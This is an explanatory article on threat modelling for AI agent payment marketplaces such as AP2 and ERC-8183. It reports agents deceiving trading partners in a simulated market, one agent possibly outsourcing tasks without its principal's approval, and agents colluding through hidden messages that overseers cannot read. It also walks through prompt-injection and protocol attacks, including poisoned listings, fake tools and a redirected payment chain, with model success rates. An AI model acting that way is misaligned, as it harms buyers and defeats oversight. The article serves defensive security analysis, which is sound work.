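# Threat modelling for autonomous agent marketplaces

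## How an agent marketplace works and what a threat model of one contains

An agent marketplace is a market in which software agents find offers, negotiate, pay and settle for people or firms. An agent here is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. Researchers designed payment schemes for shopping software long before today's language models existed. *SoK*, a survey of the field's security by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes the new element as the combination of autonomous payment with open-ended reasoning, untrusted tools and attacks written in ordinary language.

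A threat model describes who might attack a system, what access they would have, where they could attack and what they would want to achieve. Writing one requires a fairly detailed description of the system, because an attacker can interfere wherever one party relies on another. Most of these points of reliance occur in a single small purchase.

### One purchase, from request to dispute

A buyer tells an agent to get one camera for at most $50 and then goes offline. The agent begins with discovery, searching catalogues and perhaps querying merchants' own agents. A merchant then makes an offer of a particular camera at a particular price. The next step is authorization, in which somebody has to show that the buyer agreed to this purchase. Because the buyer is offline, that agreement has to date from before the agent filled a cart. Payment follows, then delivery. If the parcel contains the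 wrong camera or never arrives, the buyer opens a dispute.

Ordinary online payment relies on a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website to authorize a purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, replaces the click with signed records. Version 0.1 dealt mainly with buyers who stay to approve the purchase. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, extends support for purchases completed after the buyer has left, according to *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of the protocol (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026).

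The specification itself, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles. One company may play several of them, or all.

| Role | Part in the camera purchase | May a language model handle its communication? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Searches, fills the cart, drafts the mandates and carries out the purchase | Yes, and AP2 expects it |
| Merchant | Signs the checkout, checks that the agent may buy these items, fulfils the order | Yes |
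| Credential provider | Supplies the buyer's means of payment (a digital wallet, for example) and limits it to this purchase | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the payment credential fits the checkout and processes the payment | Yes |
| Trusted surface | Shows the buyer on a screen what the agent asks for, obtains consent and creates the signed mandate | No |

The last column matters because of prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Product descriptions, reviews and replies from a seller's agent can all carry such text. The fuller manual, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it counts every language model and every agent as a potential attacker, including the buyer's own. AP2 therefore tries to limit what a dishonest agent can get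 the other parties to accept, rather than guarantee that the shopping agent stays honest. It also requires every role to run its checks in deterministic code, even where a language model handles the conversation.

### Open and closed mandates

A mandate is a signed record of what a principal has authorized. AP2 has two kinds. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and the payment mandate shows the credential provider, the payment processor and any card network involved that the agent may pay for them. Either kind can be open, which sets limits in advance, or closed, which approves a specific purchase. AP2 version 0.1 instead used an Intent Mandate, which held the shopper's instructions, and a Cart Mandate, which fixed the exact item and price, as IBM's *AI gets a wallet* explains.

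When the buyer is present, only closed mandates are needed. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout. The agent then drafts two closed mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment, and passes them to the trusted surface, where the buyer sees the exact camera and price, authenticates and approves. Both mandates contain the same hash of the merchant's checkout, a short digest that changes if anything in the checkout changes. A payment approval moved to a different cart therefore fails verification. The agent takes the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token. It then takes the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed and starts the payment through its processor. Two signed receipts come back, one for the checkout and one for the payment.

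The camera buyer needs the other flow, in which the buyer gives approval before there is a cart. Before the buyer leaves, the agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, and the trusted surface displays them for approval. The checkout mandate can limit the purchase to a quantity of one, a list of acceptable items and a list of allowed merchants. The payment mandate contains the spending cap and can restrict who receives the money. AP2 defines the cap in whole cents, so $50 becomes 5,000, but one example in the documentation reads 100.50, which an implementer could easily copy. The cap applies to the final amount, so a delivery charge included in the checkout counts against it. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task.

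After the buyer goes offline, the agent finds a camera and the merchant signs a checkout. The agent then drafts the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. Each closed mandate contains the hash of the checkout and a hash of the open mandate it derives from. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates, the merchant receives the open and closed checkout mandates, and each checks that the closed mandate stays within the limits in the open one. A merchant that cannot tell whether the purchase is within a limit may return an error and bring the buyer back to approve it personally.

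The limit on items works on product identifiers, so the shopping agent has to turn "one camera" into a list of catalogue numbers before the buyer signs. Only the buyer, reading the screen, checks whether that list matches what they had in mind. Aviv and colleagues make the same reservation in their security requirements. Verifiers enforce the limits as written, but the requirement does not assume that those limits express the buyer's intent.

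AP2 covers authorization and payment but very little after that. Its two receipts record that the merchant accepted the checkout and that the processor accepted the payment, but neither shows that a camera arrived. If the buyer complains, the two mandates and the two receipts together show what each party saw and approved. AP2 specifies how to verify these records as evidence but does not specify how to resolve a dispute. The documentation suggests that card networks would decide disputes, as they do now.

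### Markets that hold the money until someone approves the work

Other designs start from delivery, such as escrow markets, where a third party or a program holds the payment until agreed conditions are met. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, is the example closest to a standard, though it was still a draft in late 2026. In it, a client pays for a job, a provider does it, and an evaluator decides whether the work meets the terms. The evaluator may be a person, an agent or a program, and may also be the client.

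A job passes through four states: Open, Funded, Submitted and Terminal. The client creates the job as Open and names the evaluator and an expiry time. The job becomes Funded once the client and provider agree a price and the client pays it into the contract, after which the client cannot withdraw the money alone. It becomes Submitted when the provider hands in a reference to the finished work. Only the evaluator may then complete the job, which pays the provider, or reject it, which refunds the client. A Terminal job is Completed, Rejected or Expired. The client may also reject a job while it is Open, and the evaluator may reject it while it is Funded. After the expiry time, anyone may trigger a refund of a Funded or Submitted job, which makes it Expired. Crapis and colleagues provide no arbitration, and a rejection or an expiry is final.

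If the camera buyer used such a market, the agent, as client, would lock at most $50 in the contract. The seller would ship the camera and submit a 32-byte reference to it, typically a hash of some file. The contract has no access to the parcel, so the evaluator would have to rely on outside evidence such as a courier's record. This is one reason the design suits digital services better than cameras.

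AP2 produces strong evidence of what the buyer authorized but none about the delivered goods. ERC-8183 specifies who judges the goods, but its job record has no field for a principal's mandate, so nothing in the core standard shows that the client's agent had permission to spend the money. An attacker will therefore focus on the steps before the signature in an AP2 market and on the evaluator in an ERC-8183 market. The discussion of disputes covers corrupt evaluators.

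Several other schemes handle a narrower part of the purchase. Under x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started, a web server answers a request with the status code 402 and machine-readable payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request. The card networks have mostly worked on recognising agents, according to Vorniceanu (2026), who draws on the payments consultant Chris Jones. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol puts cryptographic signatures in the headers of an agent's web requests so that merchants can recognise it. Mastercard's Agent Pay ties a payment credential to one agent and one consent policy. American Express covers erroneous purchases by agents registered with it.

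### What is in commercial use in late 2026

Agents have now completed live purchases at participating European merchants within limits that consumers set, with more than 30 card issuers involved, according to The Paypers' *Visa expands agentic commerce access in Europe*. In January 2026, the industry overview *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) cited the research firm Forrester's view that agentic payments did not yet exist because people still initiated or confirmed each one, but that view is now out of date. The closest example to the camera case is a smaller purchase, described in The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, in which an agent bought a cup of coffee based on an intent the consumer had recorded in advance.

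Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) lists several changes for the 2026 holiday season, including a new ChatGPT wallet from OpenAI, Google's checkout expanding to Canada through its AI search and Gemini assistant, and a Walmart setting that caps an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. A buyer with $50 for a camera could set that limit at Walmart today. Amazon, however, blocked Meta's agent from its retail site.

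The sums agents handle remain small. The market researcher eMarketer, quoted by Digiday, forecasts that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from end to end in 2026. Mastercard's chief executive told investors that agent volumes rise every week but are not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026). In an Okta survey cited by Digiday, 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent finish a purchase without review, and 41% said they would not do it at all.

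AP2 is further from retail use than the card schemes are. It places fully delegated purchases in the "near future", and its sample agents use mock payment providers. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to examine and built their own testbed. Mao and colleagues found the escrow proposal ERC-8183 in use in early 2026 only on the platform of Virtuals Protocol, whose own agent-commerce system gave rise to it. They also repeat an unaudited figure of more than $3 million for transactions between agents on that platform without any escrow or verification. Experiments on AP2 can therefore show that an attack works, but not how often anyone attempts it in a live market.

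### Writing down a threat

Aviv and colleagues describe each threat by four elements: the actor who initiates it, the attack surface on which the actor works, the capability the actor uses, and the goal. Their surfaces fall into three groups, namely the roles and the software that runs them, the channels between roles, and the stored data and signed records. They allow six goals:

- payment without valid authorization
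- a valid signature on content the buyer did not intend
- use of an authorization beyond its scope
- a breach of confidentiality
- repudiation, meaning the denial of an approval that did take place
- prevention of a purchase the buyer did authorize

In the camera purchase, for example, the actor is a merchant with a poor camera to sell. The surface is the shopping agent, which reads the merchant's listing during discovery. The capability is control over the listing's text, which every merchant has without breaking into any system. The goal is the second of the six, a valid signature on a purchase the buyer did not intend. The merchant words the listing so that the agent prefers the poor camera to a better one at the same price, and every signature that follows is genuine. AP2's signatures protect data only after it is signed, so they do not protect the listings, messages and tool results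 that shape the purchase beforehand.

Deterministic code outside the language model compares the closed mandates with the open ones and refuses anything beyond the limits. According to AP2, this strictly bounds the worst case, but some limits are better protected than others. The credential provider checks the amount and the payee, so the $50 cap holds even if the merchant is dishonest. The merchant checks the list of acceptable items, and in this example the merchant is the attacker. To enforce the item limit at the time of purchase, rather than only have it as evidence in a dispute, a designer should therefore have deterministic code on the buyer's side inspect each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. AP2's documentation offers such a check as one way to guard the key. If the poor camera is on the list, the check will not block it, and the only remedy is to improve the list.

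A threat model also includes its assumptions. Aviv and colleagues assume that standard cryptography is sound, that implementations follow AP2's rules for cryptographic constructions and message formats, and that no language model drives the trusted surface. These assumptions are reasonable for a study of AP2, but they exclude some attacks. For instance, assuming sound cryptography rules out forged signatures.

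Analysts look for threats by working through a checklist. The best known is STRIDE, which was developed at Microsoft and sorts attacks into six categories, all of which can apply to the camera purchase. Spoofing is posing as someone else, such as a website that imitates a camera shop. Tampering is altering data, such as the price in a checkout. Repudiation occurs if the buyer falsely claims never to have approved the mandate. Information disclosure occurs if the seller learns that the buyer would pay up to $50. Denial of service occurs if a tool stalls until the mandate expires, and elevation of privilege occurs if a $50 mandate is used to spend more than $50.

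The misleading listing has no obvious place among these. The merchant poses as nobody and alters no record but its own, and the agent stays within its limits. One analyst might file the case under tampering with the agent's input and another might leave it out. MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, Outcome) asks instead in which part of an agent system the fault lies. Its seven layers are:

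1. foundation models, the language models themselves
2. data operations, which cover what agents store and retrieve
3. agent frameworks, the software that turns a model into an agent
4. deployment infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability, meaning tests and logs
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem of other agents, tools and registries

Aviv and colleagues assign the poisoning of an agent's context before signing to MAESTRO's first layer, because the attack works through the model's response to what it reads, and they assign tampering with a tool's description to the seventh. They used the framework to identify 48 threats to AP2 and scored eight of them as high risk in at least one kind of deployment. A designer can use both STRIDE for the records and channels and MAESTRO for the parts where a language model interprets something.

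### The marketplace as an extra trust boundary

Some threats are possible only in certain deployments, so Aviv and colleagues also record which architecture each threat applies to. In the simplest of their five architectures, one shopping agent talks to one merchant agent. The other four add separate tool servers for each side, teams of sub-agents, a marketplace, or a tool server that both sides share. Each architecture exposes at least one threat that the others do not.

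The marketplace changes who the merchant is. A trust boundary is a point where information or control passes between parties that do not answer to one another, so the receiving party has to check what it gets. When the agent buys directly from a camera shop, there is one boundary between them, and the shop's signature on the checkout covers it. A marketplace sits between the agent and the sellers under a single identity. It takes the agent's request, chooses among its sellers and presents the result as its own offer. The buyer's open mandate lists the marketplace as an allowed merchant, the marketplace signs the checkout, and every check succeeds. But a different firm may have set the price, may ship the camera and may hold the facts that would settle a dispute. This creates a second boundary, between the marketplace and the seller, beyond the one that the buyer's mandate governs.

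Established marketplaces guard this second boundary. Amazon and eBay check sellers' identities, business registrations and payment flows when they join and monitor them afterwards, and buyers rely on the platform because it stands behind the sale, as Vorniceanu notes. But that protection depends on the marketplace's own procedures and would vary between operators, since the AP2 records are the same whether the vetting was strict or absent. A threat model of such a market therefore needs separate entries for the operator and for the sellers behind it. Aviv and colleagues class both under the merchant actor and distinguish them by whose back-end system the attack touches.

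## Who the adversary is assumed to be

A threat model can group a marketplace operator and its sellers together as "the merchant", though they have different access and would gain different things by cheating. To describe an adversary, an analyst has to state what each party might want and what it can do without breaking into anything.

### Four parties and their starting access

Aviv and colleagues sort the possible attackers of an AP2 purchase into four classes: users, merchants, developers or operators, and external attackers. Members of the first three classes may be honest, honest but curious, or malicious, while external attackers are assumed to be malicious. An honest-but-curious buyer might probe a payment verifier to learn which purchases it accepts. The model includes honest parties because it uses the same four classes for victims.

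| Actor | What a malicious one might do | Access in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| User | Deny having approved a purchase, tamper with stored credentials | Own signing key, own mandates, and full control of the shopping agent if it runs on the user's machine |
| Merchant | Overcharge, substitute items, manipulate the catalogue | Merchant's signing key, the contents of mandates, its own servers and software releases |
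| Developer or operator | Ship a backdoored release, weaken checks, copy keys | Keys of the payment verifiers, plus the running software, releases and tool servers it is responsible for |
| External attacker | Whatever the compromised part allows | Nothing by role, but can watch traffic from a position on the network path |

Aviv and colleagues distinguish access, which an attack requires, from knowledge, which only makes the attack easier or more likely to work. They assume that merchants normally know which language model and agent framework a deployment uses. That knowledge would help a merchant word a camera listing to sway the buyer's agent.

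Default access also depends on who hosts the agent. A camera buyer who runs the shopping agent on a laptop can read and change its memory. If a provider hosts the agent, the provider has that access instead. One of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations relies on the user running the agent. A fraudster with a stolen card number runs a shopping agent and writes a low risk score into the data that accompanies the payment, so the credential provider releases the card credential without an extra check. The defence is to accept risk data only inside the signed payment mandate or with a signature from an authorized source.

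In the table of capabilities in Aviv and colleagues, none of the four actors holds the agent's own signing key by default, and users, operators and outsiders can obtain it only through a compromise. This key signs the closed mandates once the camera buyer has gone offline. Elsewhere, though, Aviv and colleagues give operators the keys of whatever they run, which would include a hosted shopping agent. They do not count the agent software itself as an actor, although it uses the key in every unattended purchase.

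### Whether the agent belongs on the list

Aviv and colleagues assign intent only to people and firms, deliberately excluding the agent as an adversary. They treat the shopping agent, the merchant's agent and the other roles as surfaces on which those people and firms act. If an agent misbehaves, they attribute the behaviour to whoever operates or has compromised it.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* takes the opposite view and treats every agent as a potential attacker because of prompt injection. This classification determines how much the other roles must verify. AP2 considers standard web security sufficient between two roles that run only deterministic code, but requires additional tamper-evident mechanisms when a language model handles the communication on either side.

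The two approaches lead to much the same design when an agent follows an injected instruction. Suppose a merchant plants an instruction in a camera listing and the shopping agent follows it. Aviv and colleagues would record the merchant as the actor and the agent as the surface, while under AP2 the verifiers would distrust the agent. The verifiers check the mandate in both cases. Naming the merchant also identifies someone the marketplace can remove.

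The harder case is an agent that harms somebody when nobody has attacked it. Aviv and colleagues list one such threat, in which the shopping agent fills in missing limits instead of asking the buyer. But their model requires an actor for every threat, and here the buyer, merchant and operator may all be honest.

Collusion raises a similar difficulty. Aviv and colleagues handle it by adding up the colluders' capabilities and giving them a shared goal, without defining a separate class of actor. That works for two firms that have agreed to cheat. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, considers agents that coordinate through messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, which an overseer can read without seeing anything wrong. He argues that such threats arise from the interaction and that securing each agent separately does not remove them. In his example, somebody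 has secretly backdoored the agents, so there is still a human adversary, but the marketplace may be unable to identify that person.

### Agents that cheat with and without instructions

An experiment can test whether agents cause harm without an adversary. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market in which agents list goods, haggle, arrange delivery and rate one another. They first ran three markets for 30 simulated days. Each had 100 agents driven by a single language model, with goods drawn from a public sample of eBay listings. They then copied each market as it stood on day 30 and ran the copies for seven more days, with one of five models driving the same 20 agents and the original model driving the other 80. The three markets, five models and three sets of instructions gave 45 runs.

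The ordinary instructions tell agents to list only what they own, describe its condition truthfully and keep personal information private. A second set adds quotas of three sales in five days and two purchases in three days. The third set tells agents to get money from other traders by, for example, listing goods they do not own and overstating the condition of items.

Wang and colleagues looked for six failures. They identified three mainly from the market's records: overstated condition, goods the seller does not own, and one item promised to several buyers. They used a language model to judge the other three: premature confirmation of a sale, disclosure of personal information in messages, and unsupported claims about reputation. The table below shows what share of the tested sellers' agreed deals the platform recorded as completed even though the item was unavailable or its condition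 was overstated.

| Tested model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

Under ordinary instructions no principal wanted to cheat, but about one deal in seven still went wrong in this way. All five models also tried to promise a single item to more than one buyer, 71 times in total. With quotas, the number rose to 107, partly because agreed deals also rose, from 1,457 to 1,921. The simulated platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so the agent has to track which items it has already promised. Reserving the item would prevent most double promises, whatever the agent's reason for making them.

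Instructions to cheat affected the models very differently. GPT-5.4 attempted to overstate the condition of goods in 677 listings, against 2 under ordinary instructions, and it usually considered the deception in its recorded reasoning beforehand. GPT-5.5 hardly ever attempted this. Under each set of instructions, GPT-5.4-mini tried 22 times to list goods it did not own. The lack of an increase is not evidence that it refuses to cheat, because it was already attempting these listings without being told to.

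In the simulation, adversarial instructions raised average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per tested agent, mostly through sales of goods the sellers had never held. Buyers could not detect this by inspecting an item, because the inspection tool returned a quality value stored with the listing and did not examine the item itself. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results as if every buyer who inspected an item had discovered the problem and refused the sale. Earnings fell to $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under adversarial ones, which eliminated almost all of the gain from cheating. A marketplace that could verify goods before releasing payment would therefore remove much of the reason to cheat.

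The simulation covers seven days after each change of instructions, with one run for each combination. Wang and colleagues do not offer its percentages as fraud rates for live platforms. The simulation does show that a trade can be dishonest even when the principal is honest. A threat model therefore needs to list the agent itself as a possible adversary, with the access its role gives it and no assumption about its motives.

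### Attribution in a live market

Unlike Wang and colleagues, traders in a live market do not know what the other agents have been told. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) found this in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, when they examined RentAHuman.ai, a site where agents post paid tasks for people. They collected 303 tasks on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the earliest postings in their data. The median price was $25 per worker.

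Of these tasks, 99 (32.7%) came through channels meant for software, 52 through account keys for the site's programming interface and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The other 204 came through the website. The channel doesn't show whether a person or a program was behind a task, since a person can use an account key and a program can operate a web browser. The site's own labels don't help either, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human.

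Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for further signs of automation. The median gap between consecutive posts was 240 seconds in the software channels and 2,021 seconds on the website. One MCP account posted 20 tasks under three names, with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some tasks asked workers to submit results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, so workers could not have used it. These signs suggest automated posting, but a person may still have chosen the tasks and started the program.

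The study separates its adversaries by the strength of the evidence for each:

- Mehta and Deshkumar observed malicious people using the site to buy abuse at scale, for example by paying workers to create large numbers of accounts.
- They partly observed agents pursuing aims their principals had not approved. An account named "Cursor Agent" outsourced seven software and design tasks, possibly without the developer's knowledge, but they could not rule out a person behind it.
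- They did not observe any agent that an attacker had taken over by prompt injection. They include this adversary because the site's design would allow it.

This is good practice for any threat model because it keeps readers from mistaking a possible attack for a documented one. The amount of abuse in the sample is less certain. Two coders agreed closely on which tasks were relevant to security, but the six classes of abuse add up to 35 tasks, while the test of screening rules counts 51 abusive ones. The paper does not explain the difference.

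Those rules are simple text and threshold checks, such as flagging requests to create accounts or to move the conversation off the site. They caught the 51 tasks with one false alarm. But the rules would probably do worse on new tasks, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the same 303 tasks. The pair also accept that a careful poster could evade the rules by rephrasing.

For the camera purchase, defences should be chosen by access rather than motive. If a seller's agent promises one camera to two buyers, the seller may have ordered it, a third party may have injected the instruction, or the agent may have miscounted its stock. Reserving the camera helps in each case. Motive matters afterwards, when somebody has to decide who pays.

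### Attacks on the protocol and attacks on the model

Some attacks would work even against an agent with perfect judgement. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) calls an attack on a platform structural if, for every language model the platform might run, the attacker has some way of carrying it out that succeeds with probability 1. It calls an attack semantic if its probability of success depends on the model. The misleading camera listing is semantic, because it may deceive one model and not another. A payment service that fails to check who is calling it has a structural flaw, which a better shopping agent would not fix.

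Defending against structural attacks requires a change to the protocol or its code, while defending against semantic attacks requires a more resistant model or a check on what the model proposes to do. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tests AP2 by prompt injection, which is a semantic attack.

The two definitions do not cover every attack. One that worked half the time on every model would fit neither. Race conditions come close to this, because their success depends on when two requests arrive. Louck counts them as structural by assuming an attacker who can control the timing.

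Louck also defines adversaries by what they can do, whereas Aviv and colleagues start from who they are. A rogue service controls the content it supplies to agents, a network adversary can read traffic or server logs, and a concurrent attacker can send several requests at once. A dishonest merchant could be any of the three.

Louck examined three platforms: CoralOS, a server that coordinates several agents and pays through escrow on the Solana blockchain; Fetch.ai's uAgents, a framework whose agents find one another through a central registry; and the sample code for AP2 version 0.2.0. Louck reports 33 findings, with 11 for CoralOS, 8 for Fetch.ai and 14 for AP2. One CoralOS finding is a chain of three other CoralOS findings, so there are 32 separate flaws, which Louck groups by root cause.

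| Root cause | Adversary | Flaws | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform accepts registry or marketplace content without an integrity check | Rogue service | 3 | Sign the content and verify the signature |
| Platform takes the payment address from an untrusted source | Rogue service | 3 | Bind the address to a verified identity |
| Credentials travel where others can read them, such as in logs | Network adversary | 4 | Keep credentials out of web addresses and logs |
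| Platform checks payment state and updates it in separate steps | Concurrent attacker | 9 | Make the check and the update a single step |
| Platform authenticates callers but does not enforce what they may do | Rogue service | 13 | Check the caller's permission for each action |
| Poisoned descriptions manipulate the agent's behaviour | Rogue service | Overlaps with the first cause | Treat descriptions as untrusted and show the payee to the user |

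The first five causes are structural and the sixth is semantic. The flaws combine in a chain of three stages. A rogue marketplace supplies a poisoned description of a payment agent, a secret leaked into the server's logs lets the attacker join the session, and a rogue remote server supplies the attacker's payment address. Louck carried out all three stages in one run. The demonstration ended when the platform accepted the false address, and no payment was transferred on the blockchain.

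Louck reports a 100% success rate for structural attacks wherever he measured them live. The live tests cover most of the CoralOS findings but only one AP2 finding and little of Fetch.ai. Most of the other findings rest on code analysis, which can show that a flaw exists but not that an attacker could reach it in a particular deployment.

The classification is also loose in places. One Fetch.ai program creates two wallet keys and saves the wrong one, so money sent to the first address becomes inaccessible after a restart. Louck files this under untrusted payment addresses, but the bug, though serious, needs no attacker and so does not fit his own definition of an attack. The 33 entries are better read as design and coding faults than as distinct ways to steal.

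### How much the model matters

Louck separately tested the semantic part of the CoralOS attack, which is whether an agent that receives a poisoned description then pays the attacker. This depends on the model, whereas the platform delivers the description whichever model the agent runs. He gave eight models the task with three wordings of the injected instruction, at three settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. He ran each combination 20 times, for 180 trials per model and 1,440 in total. A trial counted as a success for the attacker only if the model selected the attacker's address as the one to pay, not if it merely quoted the address in a refusal.

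GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash paid the attacker in 100% of trials, Mistral Large in 99%, GPT-4o in 68% and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never paid the attacker.

Claude 3 Haiku is a small model and resisted every time, so size does not explain this pattern. Louck attributes the difference to alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. That is plausible, but the study compares finished products from different companies and does not vary the training, so it cannot isolate the cause.

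Even when no attack succeeded in 180 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate reaches about 2%. More importantly, the trials used three wordings fixed in advance, while a real attacker could keep rewriting the instruction until one version worked, and a marketplace gives a merchant many chances to try.

Seven of the eight models also date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents people use in late 2026. Wang and colleagues' experiment includes newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but it measures what agents do when their own instructions tell them to cheat, while Louck measures whether a stranger's text can redirect them. A model could refuse the stranger and still obey a dishonest principal. Even with newer models, a designer has to test the particular model in use and repeat the test after replacing it.

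### How assumptions shape the findings

Louck and, separately, Aviv and colleagues studied version 0.2 of AP2 and listed rather different threats. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions. Aviv and colleagues assume that AP2's own rules are implemented correctly, so an attacker in their model cannot forge a signature or swap one mandate for another. They still examine whatever AP2 leaves to the implementer, such as how long a key remains valid. Under these assumptions, the attacker's best option is to influence the agent before anything is signed, as most of their proofs of concept do.

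Louck read the sample code without that assumption. In the Python version, if the file of trusted certificates is missing, the credential provider skips the certificate check. It would then accept a mandate signed with a certificate that anyone could have made. In the camera purchase, the attacker would not need to mislead the shopping agent, or even involve it. The defence is for the credential provider to refuse every mandate when it has no trusted certificates.

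This flaw is one of three that Louck found only in the Python code; the Go version handles them correctly. He found eight more in both versions or in code they share, and he attributes another three to the specification. One of these is that, he says, the specification leaves limits on payees unenforced.

How much these faults matter depends on whether developers copy them. They are in sample code rather than a payment service, and Google's reward programme for reported vulnerabilities declined Louck's AP2 reports. But developers often start from samples, and can easily copy a fault that is present in both versions. The three faults attributed to the specification also call for some caution, because Louck describes AP2 in terms of Intent and Cart mandates, which belong to version 0.1, while the code he analysed is from version 0.2.0.

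His own assumptions leave gaps too. He excludes the full compromise of a platform, so his model omits an operator who ships a backdoored release, a central figure for Aviv and colleagues. He also assumes that each platform runs in its default configuration, but a firm that allowed payments only to approved addresses would already block some of the attacks he describes.

Aviv and colleagues tested how complete their list of 48 threats was by comparing it with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to apply the STRIDE checklist. The tool produced 124 attack scenarios over five runs, one for each architecture. These covered 32 of the 48 threats at least in part and added no new ones. Two outside reviewers accepted the other 16 as valid and distinct.

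The comparison supports using a method designed for agents, since the tool missed 4 of the 10 threats involving manipulated meaning. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the tool and the researchers worked from the same account of AP2's roles and security properties, which the researchers acknowledge may have increased the agreement. Neither method could show whether a program departs from its description, which requires examining the code that will handle the purchase.

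## Identity: impersonation, multiple identities and hidden sellers

Buyers, sellers and operators can hold one another to their roles only if they can tell who is who. Identifying an agent involves four questions, and evidence that answers one usually leaves the others open.

| Question | Attack that exploits it | Example in the camera purchase | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which key signed? | Key theft | A thief signs closed mandates with the agent's stolen key | Keep keys in protected hardware, with one role and a short life each |
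| Which software is running? | Model substitution | A seller replaces the model that earned its good ratings | Test behaviour repeatedly, and treat a new model as a new agent |
| Which principal answers for it? | Impersonation, hidden sellers | A fake shop takes the order under a retailer's name | Check the name against a source the shop does not control |
| Do two agents belong to one party? | Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many | Thirty "customers" rate a seller who runs all of them | Make each identity costly, or have one authority issue them |

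Two recent proposals divide identity in a similar way. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) separates an agent's code, its behaviour, its keys and the human accountable for it. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) separates the developer, the code package, the operator and the deployment. Both divisions help with the first three questions. The fourth is harder because it concerns a pair of agents, and a credential describes only one. Credentials that name the same person show that two agents are linked, but agents can still be linked when their credentials name different people or nobody.

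### False discovery records

Before a merchant can sign a checkout, the shopping agent has to find the merchant and learn where to send messages. Many deployments do this with the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), in which each agent publishes an agent card, a document listing its identity, network address and capabilities. Aviv and colleagues point out that the specification leaves these cards unsigned. An attacker can therefore alter a card where the merchant publishes it, in transit or in a stored copy, and the shopping agent will then deal with the attacker's server as if it were the merchant's.

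A merchant can sign its card, but the signature helps only if the agent gets the merchant's key from a source other than the registry that supplied the card. A corrupted registry that supplies both can replace them together, and the signature will still verify. After a careful first check, an agent can store the keys of merchants it uses often. For new merchants, it can compare the registry's answer with a second source under separate control.

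The camera buyer has some protection even if the agent reaches an impostor. If the open payment mandate names the real shop as the only payee, the credential provider will refuse to pay anyone else. The protection disappears if the mandate doesn't restrict the payee or if the agent copied the payee from the false card.

Aviv and colleagues built a subtler attack in their testbed. The attacker answers the discovery request with a card whose identifier for the AP2 extension differs from the genuine one by a single character. A shopping agent that compares identifiers loosely accepts the card and connects to a server that supports only AP2 version 0.1. The purchase goes ahead without version 0.2's protections against reused authorizations, and neither the buyer nor the merchant sees a warning. The agent should require an exact match with a stored identifier and abandon the purchase otherwise.

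Attackers can also impersonate the tools an agent calls after discovery. In another of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a camera store and its competitor use the same payments platform, where all parties reach their tools through one shared MCP layer. The competitor offers a price-quoting tool with almost the same name as the genuine one, so some of the shopping agent's requests go to the competitor. The fake tool returns correct prices, so nothing looks wrong, but each request reveals the identifiers of a live transaction. The competitor then uses them to call functions reserved for the credential provider, which accepts the calls because they arrive over a channel it trusts.

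Either step alone would achieve little, because the first leaks information without granting any authority and the second needs a live transaction to act on. The platform can stop the first by tying each tool name to one server for the whole session, and the second by requiring every call to carry a signature that identifies the caller, its role and the transaction.

### Stolen keys

With a stolen key, the attacker does not need to mislead anyone about where messages go. The damage depends on the key:

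- The buyer's key can sign new open mandates with whatever limits the thief chooses.
- The agent's key can sign closed mandates, but only within open mandates that already exist. In the camera purchase, the thief could spend at most $50, with the payees the buyer allowed, before the mandate expires.
- The merchant's key can sign false checkouts and receipts in the shop's name.
- The keys of the credential provider or payment processor can forge payment tokens or receipts.

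AP2's separation of open and closed mandates most helps protect the agent's key, which is the most exposed because running software needs access to it while the buyer is away.

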